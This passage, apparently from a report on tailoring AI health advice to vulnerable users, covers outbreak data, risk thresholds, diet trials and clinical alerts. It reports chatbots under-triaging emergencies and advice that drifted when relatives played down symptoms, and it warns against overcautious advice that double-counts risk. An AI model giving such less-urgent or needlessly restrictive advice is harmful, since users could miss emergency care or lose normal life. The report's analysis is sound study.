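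Some complaints are false. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Luca and Zervas reported that Yelp's filter marked about 16% of restaurant reviews in the Boston area as suspicious, and that restaurants with more direct competitors received more suspicious bad reviews. If assistants steered customers away from restaurants after a few complaints, rivals would have more reason to post false ones.

### Home air sensors

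Thousands of households have cheap sensors that use a laser to estimate the amount of fine particles in the air and publish the readings online. These can show the young man with asthma that there is wildfire smoke on his street when the nearest official monitor is many miles away. They can't detect viruses, so they are of little use to the concertgoer.

The sensors' main error is fairly predictable. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data collected with the PurpleAir sensor*, compared one popular brand with official monitors and found that it read about 40% too high. Their correction uses the raw reading and the relative humidity (RH):

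corrected reading = 0.524 × raw reading − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75

At 40% humidity, the correction lowers a raw reading of 100 micrograms per cubic metre to about 55. It reduced the typical error from 8 micrograms to 3. It can't correct for a sensor listed as outdoors but kept in a kitchen, or one beside a neighbour's barbecue, so an assistant should compare several nearby sensors before telling the man to stay inside.

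### The 2026 Cyclospora outbreak

*Cyclospora* is a parasite that people usually catch from contaminated fresh produce. It causes diarrhoea that can last for weeks, and people with weak immune systems may get sicker and stay sick longer. In the summer of 2026, it caused one of the largest outbreaks of its kind in US history. Evidence pointed to the right food before there was proof, and officials later had to withdraw a laboratory result.

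Michigan usually records 40 to 50 cases of cyclosporiasis a year. *Cyclosporiasis Outbreak in Michigan, May–July 2026* (Hasan, Leahy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state found 58 in the last full week of June alone. The state warned the public on 1 July, almost two weeks before CDC's national alert. On 13 July it named lettuce as a possible source but said the data were preliminary.

The suspicion came from interviews, in which 69.6% of 3,114 patients said they had eaten at one restaurant chain, compared with 2.2% of Michigan patients in 2022–2025. The investigators had no control group of healthy people, and patients may have misremembered what they ate, but neither problem seems likely to explain such a large difference. The FDA traced deliveries back to a supplier, which recalled its lettuce on 17 July.

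Online discussion was less useful. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Uncertainty around cyclosporiasis outbreaks drives speculation and anxiety* (2026) found that social media users named lettuce most often, but also berries, coriander, onions, watermelon and broccoli. Someone who avoided all of these would have avoided the lettuce, but also a lot of food that was probably safe.

On 18 July, the FDA announced that a sample of the supplier's lettuce had tested positive for *Cyclospora*, but it withdrew the result the next day as a false positive (FDA, *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses*, 2026). The sample came from routine border screening, and the evidence linking the lettuce to the outbreak had never depended on it. Some people nevertheless concluded that lettuce was not to blame (CIDRAP, *A difficult-to-trace parasite, messaging missteps contribute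 to summer of overwhelming Cyclospora outbreaks*). Tests often miss small amounts of the parasite on food, so the lack of a positive result was weak evidence that the lettuce was safe. The FDA later found *Cyclospora* in wastewater from the processing plant and in a grower's drainage ditch (Outbreak Database, *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce*).

Official case counts were misleading in August. The total in CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) rose from 6,358 on 5 August to 12,883 on 11 September, although new infections averaged fewer than two a day in August, down from a peak of more than 1,000. The total kept rising because reports could take six weeks or more to arrive and investigators were still linking old cases to the outbreak. An assistant that relied only on the total would have judged the risk to be rising when it was falling. It should have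 looked at the dates when people fell ill, while allowing for recent cases not yet reported.

Changes in testing can distort the counts too. Young (2026) reported in *Cyclospora* that some Michigan health systems ran short of supplies and limited tests to hospital patients and people with weak immune systems. The share of tests that are positive depends less on the number of tests, but it also depends on who gets tested. *Cyclospora on the march in the US* reported that this share, in pooled data from laboratory machines across the country, rose from 1.9% in mid-June, already above the previous summer's peak of 1.2%, to 10.9% in early July.

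If the transplant recipient had lived in Michigan and asked about a salad on 13 July, a good answer would have been, "The state health department suspects lettuce, based on early interviews. This infection could make you ill for longer than it would most people, so I'd avoid raw lettuce until they know more. Thoroughly cooked vegetables are fine." The same advice would still have been right on 19 July, after the FDA withdrew its test.

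### Combining a small local sample with a regional average

Local data are more relevant to the concertgoer than national data, but there are usually fewer of them. Suppose 20 people in her neighbourhood use a symptom app and three report a new respiratory illness this week, a rate of 15%. Across the region, the rate is 4%. If her neighbourhood's true rate were also 4%, three or more of the 20 would report one about 4% of the time. An app that covered 100 such neighbourhoods would find about four apparent hotspots every week by chance.

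The assistant can combine the two rates in the same way as it combined a small group of patients with a larger one, giving the local rate a weight of n / (n + k). Here n is the number of local reporters, and k depends on how much neighbourhoods really differ:

k = p(1 − p) / v² − 1

Here, p is the regional rate and v is the standard deviation of the true neighbourhood rates, roughly how far they tend to be from the average. If v is two percentage points, k is 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.02² − 1 = 95. The local rate gets a weight of 20 / 115, or about 17%, and the combined estimate is 5.9%. If 30 of 200 local people had been ill, the local rate would still be 15%, but its weight would rise to 68% and the estimate to 11.5%.

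This method reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. If people mostly open the app when they feel ill, 200 reports will be as biased as 20, but the formula will give the 200 more weight. The method can also hide a real local outbreak. Respiratory viruses spread through a whole region, so neighbourhoods tend to have similar rates, but food poisoning may come from a single kitchen. For restaurant complaints, v should be much larger, and the assistant should give a local cluster more weight.

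### Whether vulnerable people should act on weaker signals

A transplant recipient has more to lose from a missed surge than a healthy concertgoer does, so she can reasonably take precautions at a lower chance of a surge. However, her transplant doesn't affect how much virus is circulating. When the poor signal appears, both face a 40% chance of a surge and a 1.3% chance of infection. The concertgoer's risk of severe illness is then 2.6 in 100,000, and hers is 2.6 in 10,000.

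The tenfold difference already accounts for her vulnerability. If the assistant also treated the poor signal as a good one because she is vulnerable, it would count the transplant twice and tell her that her risk was 4 in 10,000. She would then base her decision on the wrong number.

Acting on weak signals also has a downside. In a 20-week winter with five surge weeks, both the good signal and the poor one would give her four or five correct warnings, but the good signal would give one or two false alarms and the poor one about seven. If she stayed at home after every warning from the poor signal, she would give up about seven normal weeks.

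False alarms matter much less if she responds by wearing a mask. But her risk is about 1 in 10,000 even in a normal week, and if she thinks that justifies a mask, she can wear one to every concert without checking any signal. Local data are useful to her only for precautions she would take in some weeks but not others.

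## Deciding when to depart from the general advice

If a reliable signal points to a surge this week, the concertgoer's risk of severe illness from Saturday's concert is about 4 in 10,000, and the average attendee's is about 4 in 100,000. Whether either should take a precaution depends on how much of that risk it would remove and how burdensome it would be.

### The action threshold

In 1975, the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Suppose treatment does an amount of good, B, to a patient with the disease and an amount of harm, H, to a patient without it. If p is the chance of disease, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The good is larger when

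p > H / (B + H)

If the good is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 10%.

The same reasoning works for precautions. Let L be the loss from severe illness, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost, including inconvenience and lost pleasure. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus C, which the person bears whether or not she would have fallen ill. The precaution is worth taking when

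p × r × L > C

This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule with B = r × L − C and H = C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives C / (r × L), the action threshold, which is the level of risk above which a precaution is worth taking for this person.

Suppose a close-fitting mask would halve the concertgoer's risk. Then p × r is 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002, so the mask is worth wearing if its burden is below 1/5,000 of the loss from severe illness. For an average attendee at the same concert, the threshold is 1/50,000.

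Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express the rule in terms of the number of people doctors must treat to prevent one bad outcome. By this measure, people at the transplant recipient's level of risk would have to wear masks 5,000 times to prevent one severe illness, and average attendees would have to wear them 50,000 times.

Thinking in hours may make the comparison easier. Suppose both people would consider a severe illness as bad as losing five years of healthy life, or about 44,000 hours. The mask is then worth wearing for the transplant recipient if she finds it less bad than losing about nine hours of healthy life, and for the average attendee if she finds it less bad than losing about 53 minutes. Someone at average risk who hates masks could reasonably go without one, but three hours in a mask would have to be remarkably unpleasant for the transplant recipient to find it as bad as losing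 nine hours of healthy life.

Staying at home would remove all the risk from the concert, but the assistant should compare it with going in a mask, the next best option.

| Choice | Her risk | Extra risk removed | Worth it if the extra burden is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go without a mask | 4 in 10,000 | | |
| Go in a mask | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 9 hours |
| Stay at home | 0 | 2 in 10,000 | 9 hours |

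An assistant that compared staying at home with going unmasked, rather than with going masked, would double the estimated benefit of staying at home. If missing the singer's last tour would be as bad for her as losing 12 hours of healthy life, she should go and wear the mask.

### Uncertainty, permanent harm and cheap precautions

If her relative risk could be anywhere from 5 to 20 instead of exactly 10, her risk this week is between 2 and 8 in 10,000. Suppose wearing a mask amounts to losing one hour. The action threshold for wearing one is then about 0.5 in 10,000, far below the range, so she should wear it whatever her exact risk. The threshold for staying at home instead of going in a mask is about 5.5 in 10,000, which is inside the range, so whether she should stay at home depends on where in the range her risk is.

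When the range includes the threshold, the assistant should use the average risk rather than the worst case. If risks of 2, 4 and 8 in 10,000 were equally likely, the average would be 4.7 in 10,000, and she should still go. An assistant that always used the highest figure would tell her to stay at home, and over many such decisions she would give up more than she gained.

Permanent harm raises L. A severe infection could destroy the transplant recipient's kidney and return her to dialysis, a loss the average attendee doesn't face. If she considers that outcome as bad as losing ten years instead of five, the mask is worth up to 18 hours. The assistant should count this harm once, as part of the loss, and not also lower the threshold "to be safe". Missing the concert would be permanent too, because the singer won't tour again. If the band played every month, she would lose little by waiting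 for a quieter week.

A fairly small risk is enough to justify an easy precaution, so an assistant can recommend one without a precise estimate of the person's risk. It makes sense to start with the easiest precaution and stop when the next one is no longer worth the extra burden.

### When to ask and when to refer

Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold and treats above the higher one. Between the two, a test is worthwhile because its result could change the decision. For an assistant, the equivalent of a test is asking the user a question or referring her to her clinician.

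Suppose the transplant team has blood results showing whether the concertgoer's immune system is unusually weak. One recipient in ten has this weakness and faces a risk of 22 in 10,000, while the others face a risk of 2 in 10,000. The average is still 4 in 10,000, so without the results she should go in a mask. But if she is in the weaker group, staying at home would gain her about 48 hours and lose her 12, a net gain of 36. She has a one in ten chance of being in that group, so finding out is worth about 3.6 hours, which clearly justifies a 20-minute phone call to the team.

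Referral is best when the clinician has knowledge or abilities that the user and the assistant lack, the answer could change what the user does, and it can arrive in time. Changing a drug dose always needs a clinician, and so does choosing an antiviral that is safe with tacrolimus. However, if nobody at the clinic can answer before Saturday, "ask your doctor" leaves the woman with no advice, so the assistant should also tell her what to do if she can't get through.

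### The neutropenic diet

An untested precaution can seem too sensible to question. Neutropenia is a shortage of neutrophils, the white blood cells that kill bacteria, and it often follows intensive chemotherapy or a stem cell transplant. Chemotherapy also damages the gut lining, so bacteria in food might pass into the blood. For this reason, hospitals have long given these patients a "neutropenic diet", which usually bans raw fruit, raw vegetables and many other foods. The idea dates from the 1960s, and over 90% of the transplant centres in a 23-country survey in 2015–16 still used the diet (Jahns, Hübner and colleagues, 2025, *A Neutropenic Diet in Haemato-Oncological Patients Receiving High-Dose Therapy*).

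That review covered five randomised trials, led by van Tiel, Gardner, Lassiter, Radhakrishnan and Stella. None found a significant advantage for the strict diet, and the reviewers concluded that it did not reduce infections. The largest trial, *Nonrestrictive diet does not increase infections during post-HSCT neutropenia* (Stella, Marasco and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the strict diet was an unnecessary burden. *Randomized Noninferiority Trial of a Liberalized Diet Versus the Neutropenic Diet* (Wingard, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later reported a very different result.

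| Trial | Participants | Measure | Strict diet | Freer diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Tiel | 20 | Median days of abnormal temperature per course of chemotherapy | 3 | 6 |
| Gardner | 153 | Major infection | 29% | 35% |
| Lassiter | 46 | Infection found by blood culture | 28% | 30% |
| Radhakrishnan | 200, including 131 children | Major infection | 25% | 32% |
| Stella and colleagues | 222 | Infection of at least moderate severity, or death | 65% | 61% |
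| Wingard and colleagues | 214 | Major infection | 20.2% | 31.4% |

Wingard and colleagues tested whether the freer diet was "noninferior", meaning that it raised the rate of major infection by no more than 10 percentage points. They stopped the trial early because infections on the freer diet had passed a limit set in advance. The rate was 11.2 points higher on the freer diet, with a margin of error from −0.4 to 22.9. The trial gives good reason to doubt that dropping the strict diet is safe, but it doesn't prove that the strict diet prevents infections, because the margin just includes zero and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects. HealthDay (2025) went too far in reporting that the diet effectively protected patients.

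The older evidence was also weaker than the reviewers' conclusion suggested. In four of the five earlier trials, the group on the freer diet did slightly worse on the measure in the table. Each difference could easily have been chance, but small trials can miss a real difference. The margin of error in the Stella trial runs from about 16 fewer infections per 100 patients on the freer diet to about 9 more, so a true increase of five per 100 would fit both that trial and Wingard's. The patients also differed, since most of Stella's had received their own stem cells back and few had acute leukaemia, whose treatment can leave patients without neutrophils for weeks.

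Some evidence instead links the strict diet to more infections. *Managing the Risk of Foodborne Infections in Pediatric Patients with Cancer* describes a study of 726 adult transplant patients' records, in which those on a general hospital diet had fewer confirmed infections. A pooled analysis cited in *The neutropenic diet and its impacts on clinical, nutritional, and lifestyle outcomes* found 25% more infections on the strict diet among stem cell transplant recipients. Comparisons based on records are less reliable than randomised trials because doctors may have given the strict diet to sicker patients. The question is still open, and researchers published a plan for a new review, *Role of neutropenic diet in prevention of infection and graft-versus-host disease*, in May 2026.

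The strict diet has drawbacks, but trial results differ on how large they are. In the Stella trial, patients on the strict diet had lost 3.7 kg after a month, compared with 2.7 kg on the freer diet, and 16% said the diet hadn't spoiled their eating, compared with 35% on the freer diet. Wingard and colleagues found no improvement in calorie intake on the freer diet, and nearly two-thirds of patients in both groups had serious nutritional problems.

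If the strict diet prevents five major infections per 100 patients, 20 people must follow it for a few weeks to prevent one major infection. Many patients would accept that, so an assistant shouldn't encourage someone in hospital for leukaemia treatment to ignore the diet her team has given her. It also shouldn't recommend the diet to everyone with a weak immune system. All six trials were in patients having intensive treatment for cancer, mostly blood cancers, so they provide no evidence that a kidney transplant recipient with a normal neutrophil count should give up salad.

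### What staying away costs

Avoiding company is another precaution that seems safe but can do harm. A 2015 analysis led by the psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad pooled 70 studies that followed 3.4 million people for an average of seven years. Socially isolated people were 29% more likely to die during the studies than others, and people who felt lonely were 26% more likely. Illness also makes people withdraw, so isolation probably didn't cause all of these extra deaths, although many of the studies adjusted for earlier health.

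Asking people to stay at home may also protect them less than expected. In Wales, Helen Snooks and colleagues compared about 117,000 people whom the government had told to shield in 2020 with the rest of the population. After a year, 5.9% of the shielding group and 5.7% of everyone else had a recorded COVID-19 infection. These figures give little sign of a large benefit, but they don't show that shielding failed, because the shielding group had more tests and more contact with hospitals.

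Each evening at home also becomes a greater sacrifice as the evenings add up. Suppose the transplant recipient goes out once a week for a 20-week winter, always in a mask, and her risk each time is 1 in 10,000 at the winter's average level of infection. Staying at home all winter would remove a total risk of about 1 in 500. She values that reduction at around 88 hours of healthy life, or 4.4 hours per evening. She might gladly give up one dull dinner for that, but she could lose friendships if she gave up all 20 evenings.

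An assistant that judges each invitation separately, and treats every refusal as the same small loss, may recommend 20 refusals that each look reasonable but together give her a lonely winter. It should keep track of how often it has advised her to stay at home and treat each further refusal as a greater loss.

### Getting urgency wrong in both directions

Deciding whether to send someone to hospital also involves a threshold. A needless trip takes an evening and some money, while a missed emergency can be fatal, so an assistant should recommend emergency care even when an emergency is fairly unlikely. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a condition needs, and over-triage means advising more.

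*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service in January, two days after its launch. The researchers, at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added test results or examination findings. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether something such as lack of insurance made care hard to reach. In each of the 960 answers, the service had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

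In cases with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases. It advised most of the over-triaged patients to book an ordinary appointment and none to go to the emergency department. Making every answer more cautious would have reduced under-triage of emergencies but increased over-triage of non-urgent cases.

The 52% figure comes from just four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It represents 33 of 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service missed no emergencies. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but failed when the danger depended on how an illness was likely to progress. In one asthma case, it identified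 an early sign of failing breathing but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when family or friends played down the symptoms. That is a fourfold increase, though readers could mistake the reported odds ratio of 11.7 for a twelvefold one. Of the 40 answers that shifted with or without such a remark, 21 moved towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear cases. Even so, if the concertgoer develops a fever and her husband says it's only a cold, the assistant shouldn't change its advice because of his opinion, though it might if he adds a fact, such as a normal temperature an hour later.

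OpenAI disputed the result. Its spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers' prompt did require the service to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, family remarks and so on, to six leading models in several formats. On the same four emergency vignettes, the models' under-triage rate was:

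- 17% with the original wording and answer format
- 50% when the patient wrote naturally and the model answered in ordinary prose
- 21% when the patient wrote naturally and the model had to choose one letter

Every prose "miss" was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no level for care later the same day. But the models typically told patients to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Sixty percent of all prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor who audited a sample also disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

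The replication shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how the service would have done in a normal conversation. The asthma vignette without test results is still a concern, because in every format most answers recommended something less than emergency care.

Newer models also make these mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 respiratory questions in July. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The chatbots had no records and couldn't ask questions, so they might do better or worse in a longer conversation.

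Written rules may help because a developer can lower the threshold for escalating a fever in transplant recipients without changing the advice for everyone else. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system used by Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp. A language model extracts the symptoms from each message, and ordinary software applies rules that follow clinicians' reasoning. The system has handled 152,421 questions and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Noora Health reports an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies.

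### Harm from what the assistant leaves out

Dangerous medical advice seems to result more often from leaving out something important than from recommending something wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, altered to protect the patients. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do. In the latest version of the paper, which covers models released in 2026, following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

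The scoring probably exaggerates the share of omissions. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might have handled without a prompt. A patient using an assistant alone has no doctor to fill these gaps, so omissions could matter more for her than for the doctors in the test.

*IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, also found more harm from omission than from wrong advice in all six models it tested. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, and no model scored above 0.61 for harmful advice. A version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so there is some reason to doubt the ranking of the models.

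An assistant advising the concertgoer should also tell her what to do if she gets a fever afterwards. The usual advice is to rest at home, but a transplant recipient with a fever should call her transplant team the same day. Leaving this out would be a serious omission even if the advice about masks were excellent, because it is the advice most likely to save her life.

### Whether looser advice needs stronger evidence

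It seems natural to demand more evidence before relaxing a precaution than before adding one. Pauker and Kassirer's formula can test this intuition. Let q be the chance that looser advice is safe for this person, S what she gains if it is, and D what she loses if it isn't. Loosening is worthwhile when

q > D / (S + D)

Suppose the transplant recipient asks whether she can have the live yellow fever vaccine for a holiday. If a fatal infection would be 999 times as bad as missing the trip, the assistant would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the vaccine was safe for her. Suppose also that the frail man of 85 who is losing weight asks whether he can go back to full-fat milk. If further weight loss would do him nine times as much harm as the extra fat, the assistant would need to be only 10% sure that the switch is right for him. It would therefore need weaker evidence to relax his restriction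 than to keep it.

So the strength of evidence required should depend on the stakes. But looser advice often needs more checking, because an assistant needs only one good reason to advise against something and must rule out every such reason before saying it is fine. If that takes ten checks that are each 99% reliable, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time, which would be more than enough for the milk but far too low for the vaccine.

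The diet trials support both sides of the argument. A hospital that demanded strong evidence before relaxing the diet would have kept it after the Stella trial, and Wingard's results suggest that this would have been wise. But the same demand for evidence helped keep an untested restriction in place for half a century. Hospitals could have tested the diet decades earlier while continuing to use it.

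### A decision procedure

An assistant could combine these rules as follows:

1. **Check for an emergency.** If symptoms suggest one, the assistant advises urgent care before discussing anything else. It doesn't lower the urgency because someone else is unworried.
2. **Use a published rule if one fits.** Specialists have often already set the threshold for the user's group.
3. **Find out what is different about this person.** Her risk may be higher, the outcome worse, the precaution less effective or its burden greater.
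4. **Check that the usual action is safe for her.** If it isn't, she needs different advice, and a clinician should choose any treatment. Paxlovid with tacrolimus is an example.
5. **Consider stricter advice.** Starting with the cheapest precaution, the assistant compares the extra risk removed, multiplied by the loss, with the extra burden. It stops when the next precaution isn't worth taking.
6. **Consider looser advice.** For each restriction she already follows, the assistant compares what she would gain without it with what she could lose, and checks that it is sure enough for those stakes.
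7. **Repeat the comparison at both ends of the risk range.** If the answer changes, the assistant asks the question most likely to settle it, or refers her if only a clinician can answer. Meanwhile, it gives the advice that is best on average.
8. **Look for omissions.** The answer should cover what to do if she falls ill, whom to call and how soon.

If nothing in steps 2 to 6 supports a change, the assistant gives the general advice. The user can still decline any precaution it recommends.

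For the concertgoer, the procedure leads to stricter advice about the evening and different advice about treatment. The assistant might tell her, "Go and enjoy it, but wear a close-fitting mask, because there's a lot of virus about and an infection is more dangerous for you. Call your transplant team before Saturday to agree which antiviral you'd take if you caught COVID-19. If you get a fever afterwards, call them the same day."

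## What trials of clinical decision support show about tailored warnings

Advice to wear a mask and call the transplant team will protect the concertgoer only if she notices and follows it. There is little evidence on how patients respond to repeated tailored warnings from an AI assistant, but researchers have tested similar warnings on doctors for decades. Those warnings come from clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific prompts, warnings or recommendations.

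### How a warning reaches a doctor

Suppose the transplant recipient sees her family doctor about a chest infection, and he starts to prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise tacrolimus to toxic levels.

1. The software reads the new prescription and her record, which lists tacrolimus.
2. It applies a rule, such as "if the patient takes tacrolimus and the new drug is clarithromycin, show an alert". Some systems instead use a statistical model that estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, and show an alert when the chance passes a threshold.
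3. The alert appears. It may block the screen until the doctor responds, or sit in a corner where he can ignore it.
4. The doctor accepts the alert by changing the prescription, or overrides it and carries on. Some systems require him to give a reason.

The alert depends on the record, so if her hospital supplies the tacrolimus and the family doctor's list leaves it out, he will see no warning.

### Effects on care and on health

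*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) is the main summary of the evidence. It pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (margin of error 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the software would raise the figure to about 45%.

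Results varied far more than chance would explain. In the most successful quarter of trials, the gain ranged from 10 to 62 points. Gains were much larger in trials in children's medicine than in other trials, but no feature the researchers examined, including this one, explained most of the variation.

Effects on patients' health were much smaller. Thirty trials reported results such as blood pressure control, bleeding or death, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. (*Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, a 2025 review, misquotes this as 3%.) The effect is small partly because most mistakes do no harm. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of medication errors lead to an injury. Software that prevented 100 errors might therefore prevent one injury, and few trials are large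 enough to detect that.

Tsang and colleagues pooled 74 randomised trials from general practice and similar settings, with apparently better results. The odds ratio was 1.46 for safer use of medicines, 1.77 for other safety measures such as timely tests, and 1.17 for avoiding harm to patients. An announcement from their research centre, NIHR PSRC Greater Manchester's *Digital tools in GP practices can help reduce patient harm, study finds* (2026), reported the 1.46 as a 46% improvement in medication safety, which treats an odds ratio as a relative risk. From a starting point of 39.4%, an odds ratio of 1.46 gives 48.7%, a relative improvement of about a quarter.

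Even that may overstate the benefit, because small trials with disappointing results seem to be missing from the literature. The trials at low risk of bias gave an odds ratio of 1.27 for medicines, which would raise 39.4% to about 45%, the same as in the older review. Only 12 trials had data on harm to patients. If 50 patients in 1,000 would otherwise come to harm, the pooled result implies that about 43 would with decision support.

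Deaths are the hardest outcome to change. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* pooled seven studies and found 24% lower odds of death, but the margin of error just included no effect. Some individual systems have done better. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a pneumonia tool built into doctors' normal workflow that was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days among 6,848 patients.

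Alerts can also do harm, although the clearest sign of this is hard to interpret. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* cites a trial of alerts that told doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. In the trial's non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those who received usual care. The gap appeared only in those hospitals, and the alerts made no difference overall, so it may have been chance.

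### Why doctors ignore alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts about medicines. Many overrides were sensible, often because the doctor planned to monitor the patient or the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, but from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the doctors or the alerts are at fault.

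Two studies found that prescribers sometimes override warnings they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in American primary care, where the software already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Among the heaviest overriders, reviewers judged 68.2% of sampled overrides appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs and kidney function, and found that only 29.4% of sampled overrides were appropriate. Prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode 70%.

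Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many that did not matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for it in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York. One was that people are overloaded and can't pick out the useful warnings from the rest. The other was that people respond less to any alert as it becomes familiar.

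The data fitted overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. However, six newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over the following months.

The result for repeated reminders needs some caution because cause and effect could be reversed. A reminder about a flu vaccine usually stops once the doctor gives the vaccine, so doctors who decline more reminders will see more repeats. The researchers observed existing practice and did not vary the number of reminders at random.

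Public health messages show a similar pattern. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each additional message per week cut the odds that health workers would remember a message's content by 41.2%. If 60% of workers would have remembered a message, one more message a week would lower that share to about 47%. The estimate is imprecise, and the study did not measure whether workers acted on the messages.

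### Fewer, ranked and more specific alerts

The best direct evidence supports removing the least useful alerts. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Doctors then gave 12% fewer of those combinations, after adjustment for differences between patients. Four of the units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial partly compared a short list of alerts with none.

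The evidence for ranking alerts by severity is weaker. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same drug interaction rules. Only one hospital ranked its warnings by severity. Doctors there complied with 29% of moderate warnings, which they could override, compared with 10% at the other hospital. They complied with all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital, largely because their system didn't allow them to override those warnings.

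Blocking an action can also be dangerous. A 2010 trial led by Brian Strom tested an alert that made it very difficult for doctors to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors who received the alert changed 57% of prescriptions, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

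Kwan and colleagues also compared trials with and without particular design features. The differences below are in percentage points of recommended care.

| Feature | Trials with it | Difference in gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor must respond and record a reason | 20 | +4.8 | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| Doctor can act directly from the alert | 58 | +4.4 | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| Alert interrupts the doctor's work | 55 | +3.2 | −0.4 to 6.7 |
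| Designers considered alert fatigue | 17 | +1.7 | −3.5 to 6.8 |
| Designers consulted users | 7 | +0.1 | −7.3 to 7.5 |
| Appearance depends on urgency | 3 | −0.5 | −11.4 to 10.4 |
| Alert gives patient-specific information | 107 | −4.4 | −9.8 to 1.0 |

Only the top two rows show differences that are unlikely to be due to chance, and even these are uncertain. The researchers tested 18 features, so they could expect about one false positive, and trials with a given feature may also differ from the others in many other ways. The last row casts doubt on the assumption that personal warnings must work better, but only 15 trials lacked patient-specific information, and they may have addressed easier problems.

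*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013), an older analysis of 162 randomised trials, also found that systems did better when clinicians had to give a reason for overriding the advice. It found a benefit, too, when systems advised patients as well as clinicians. It is somewhat reassuring that both analyses support requiring reasons, although they probably share many trials.

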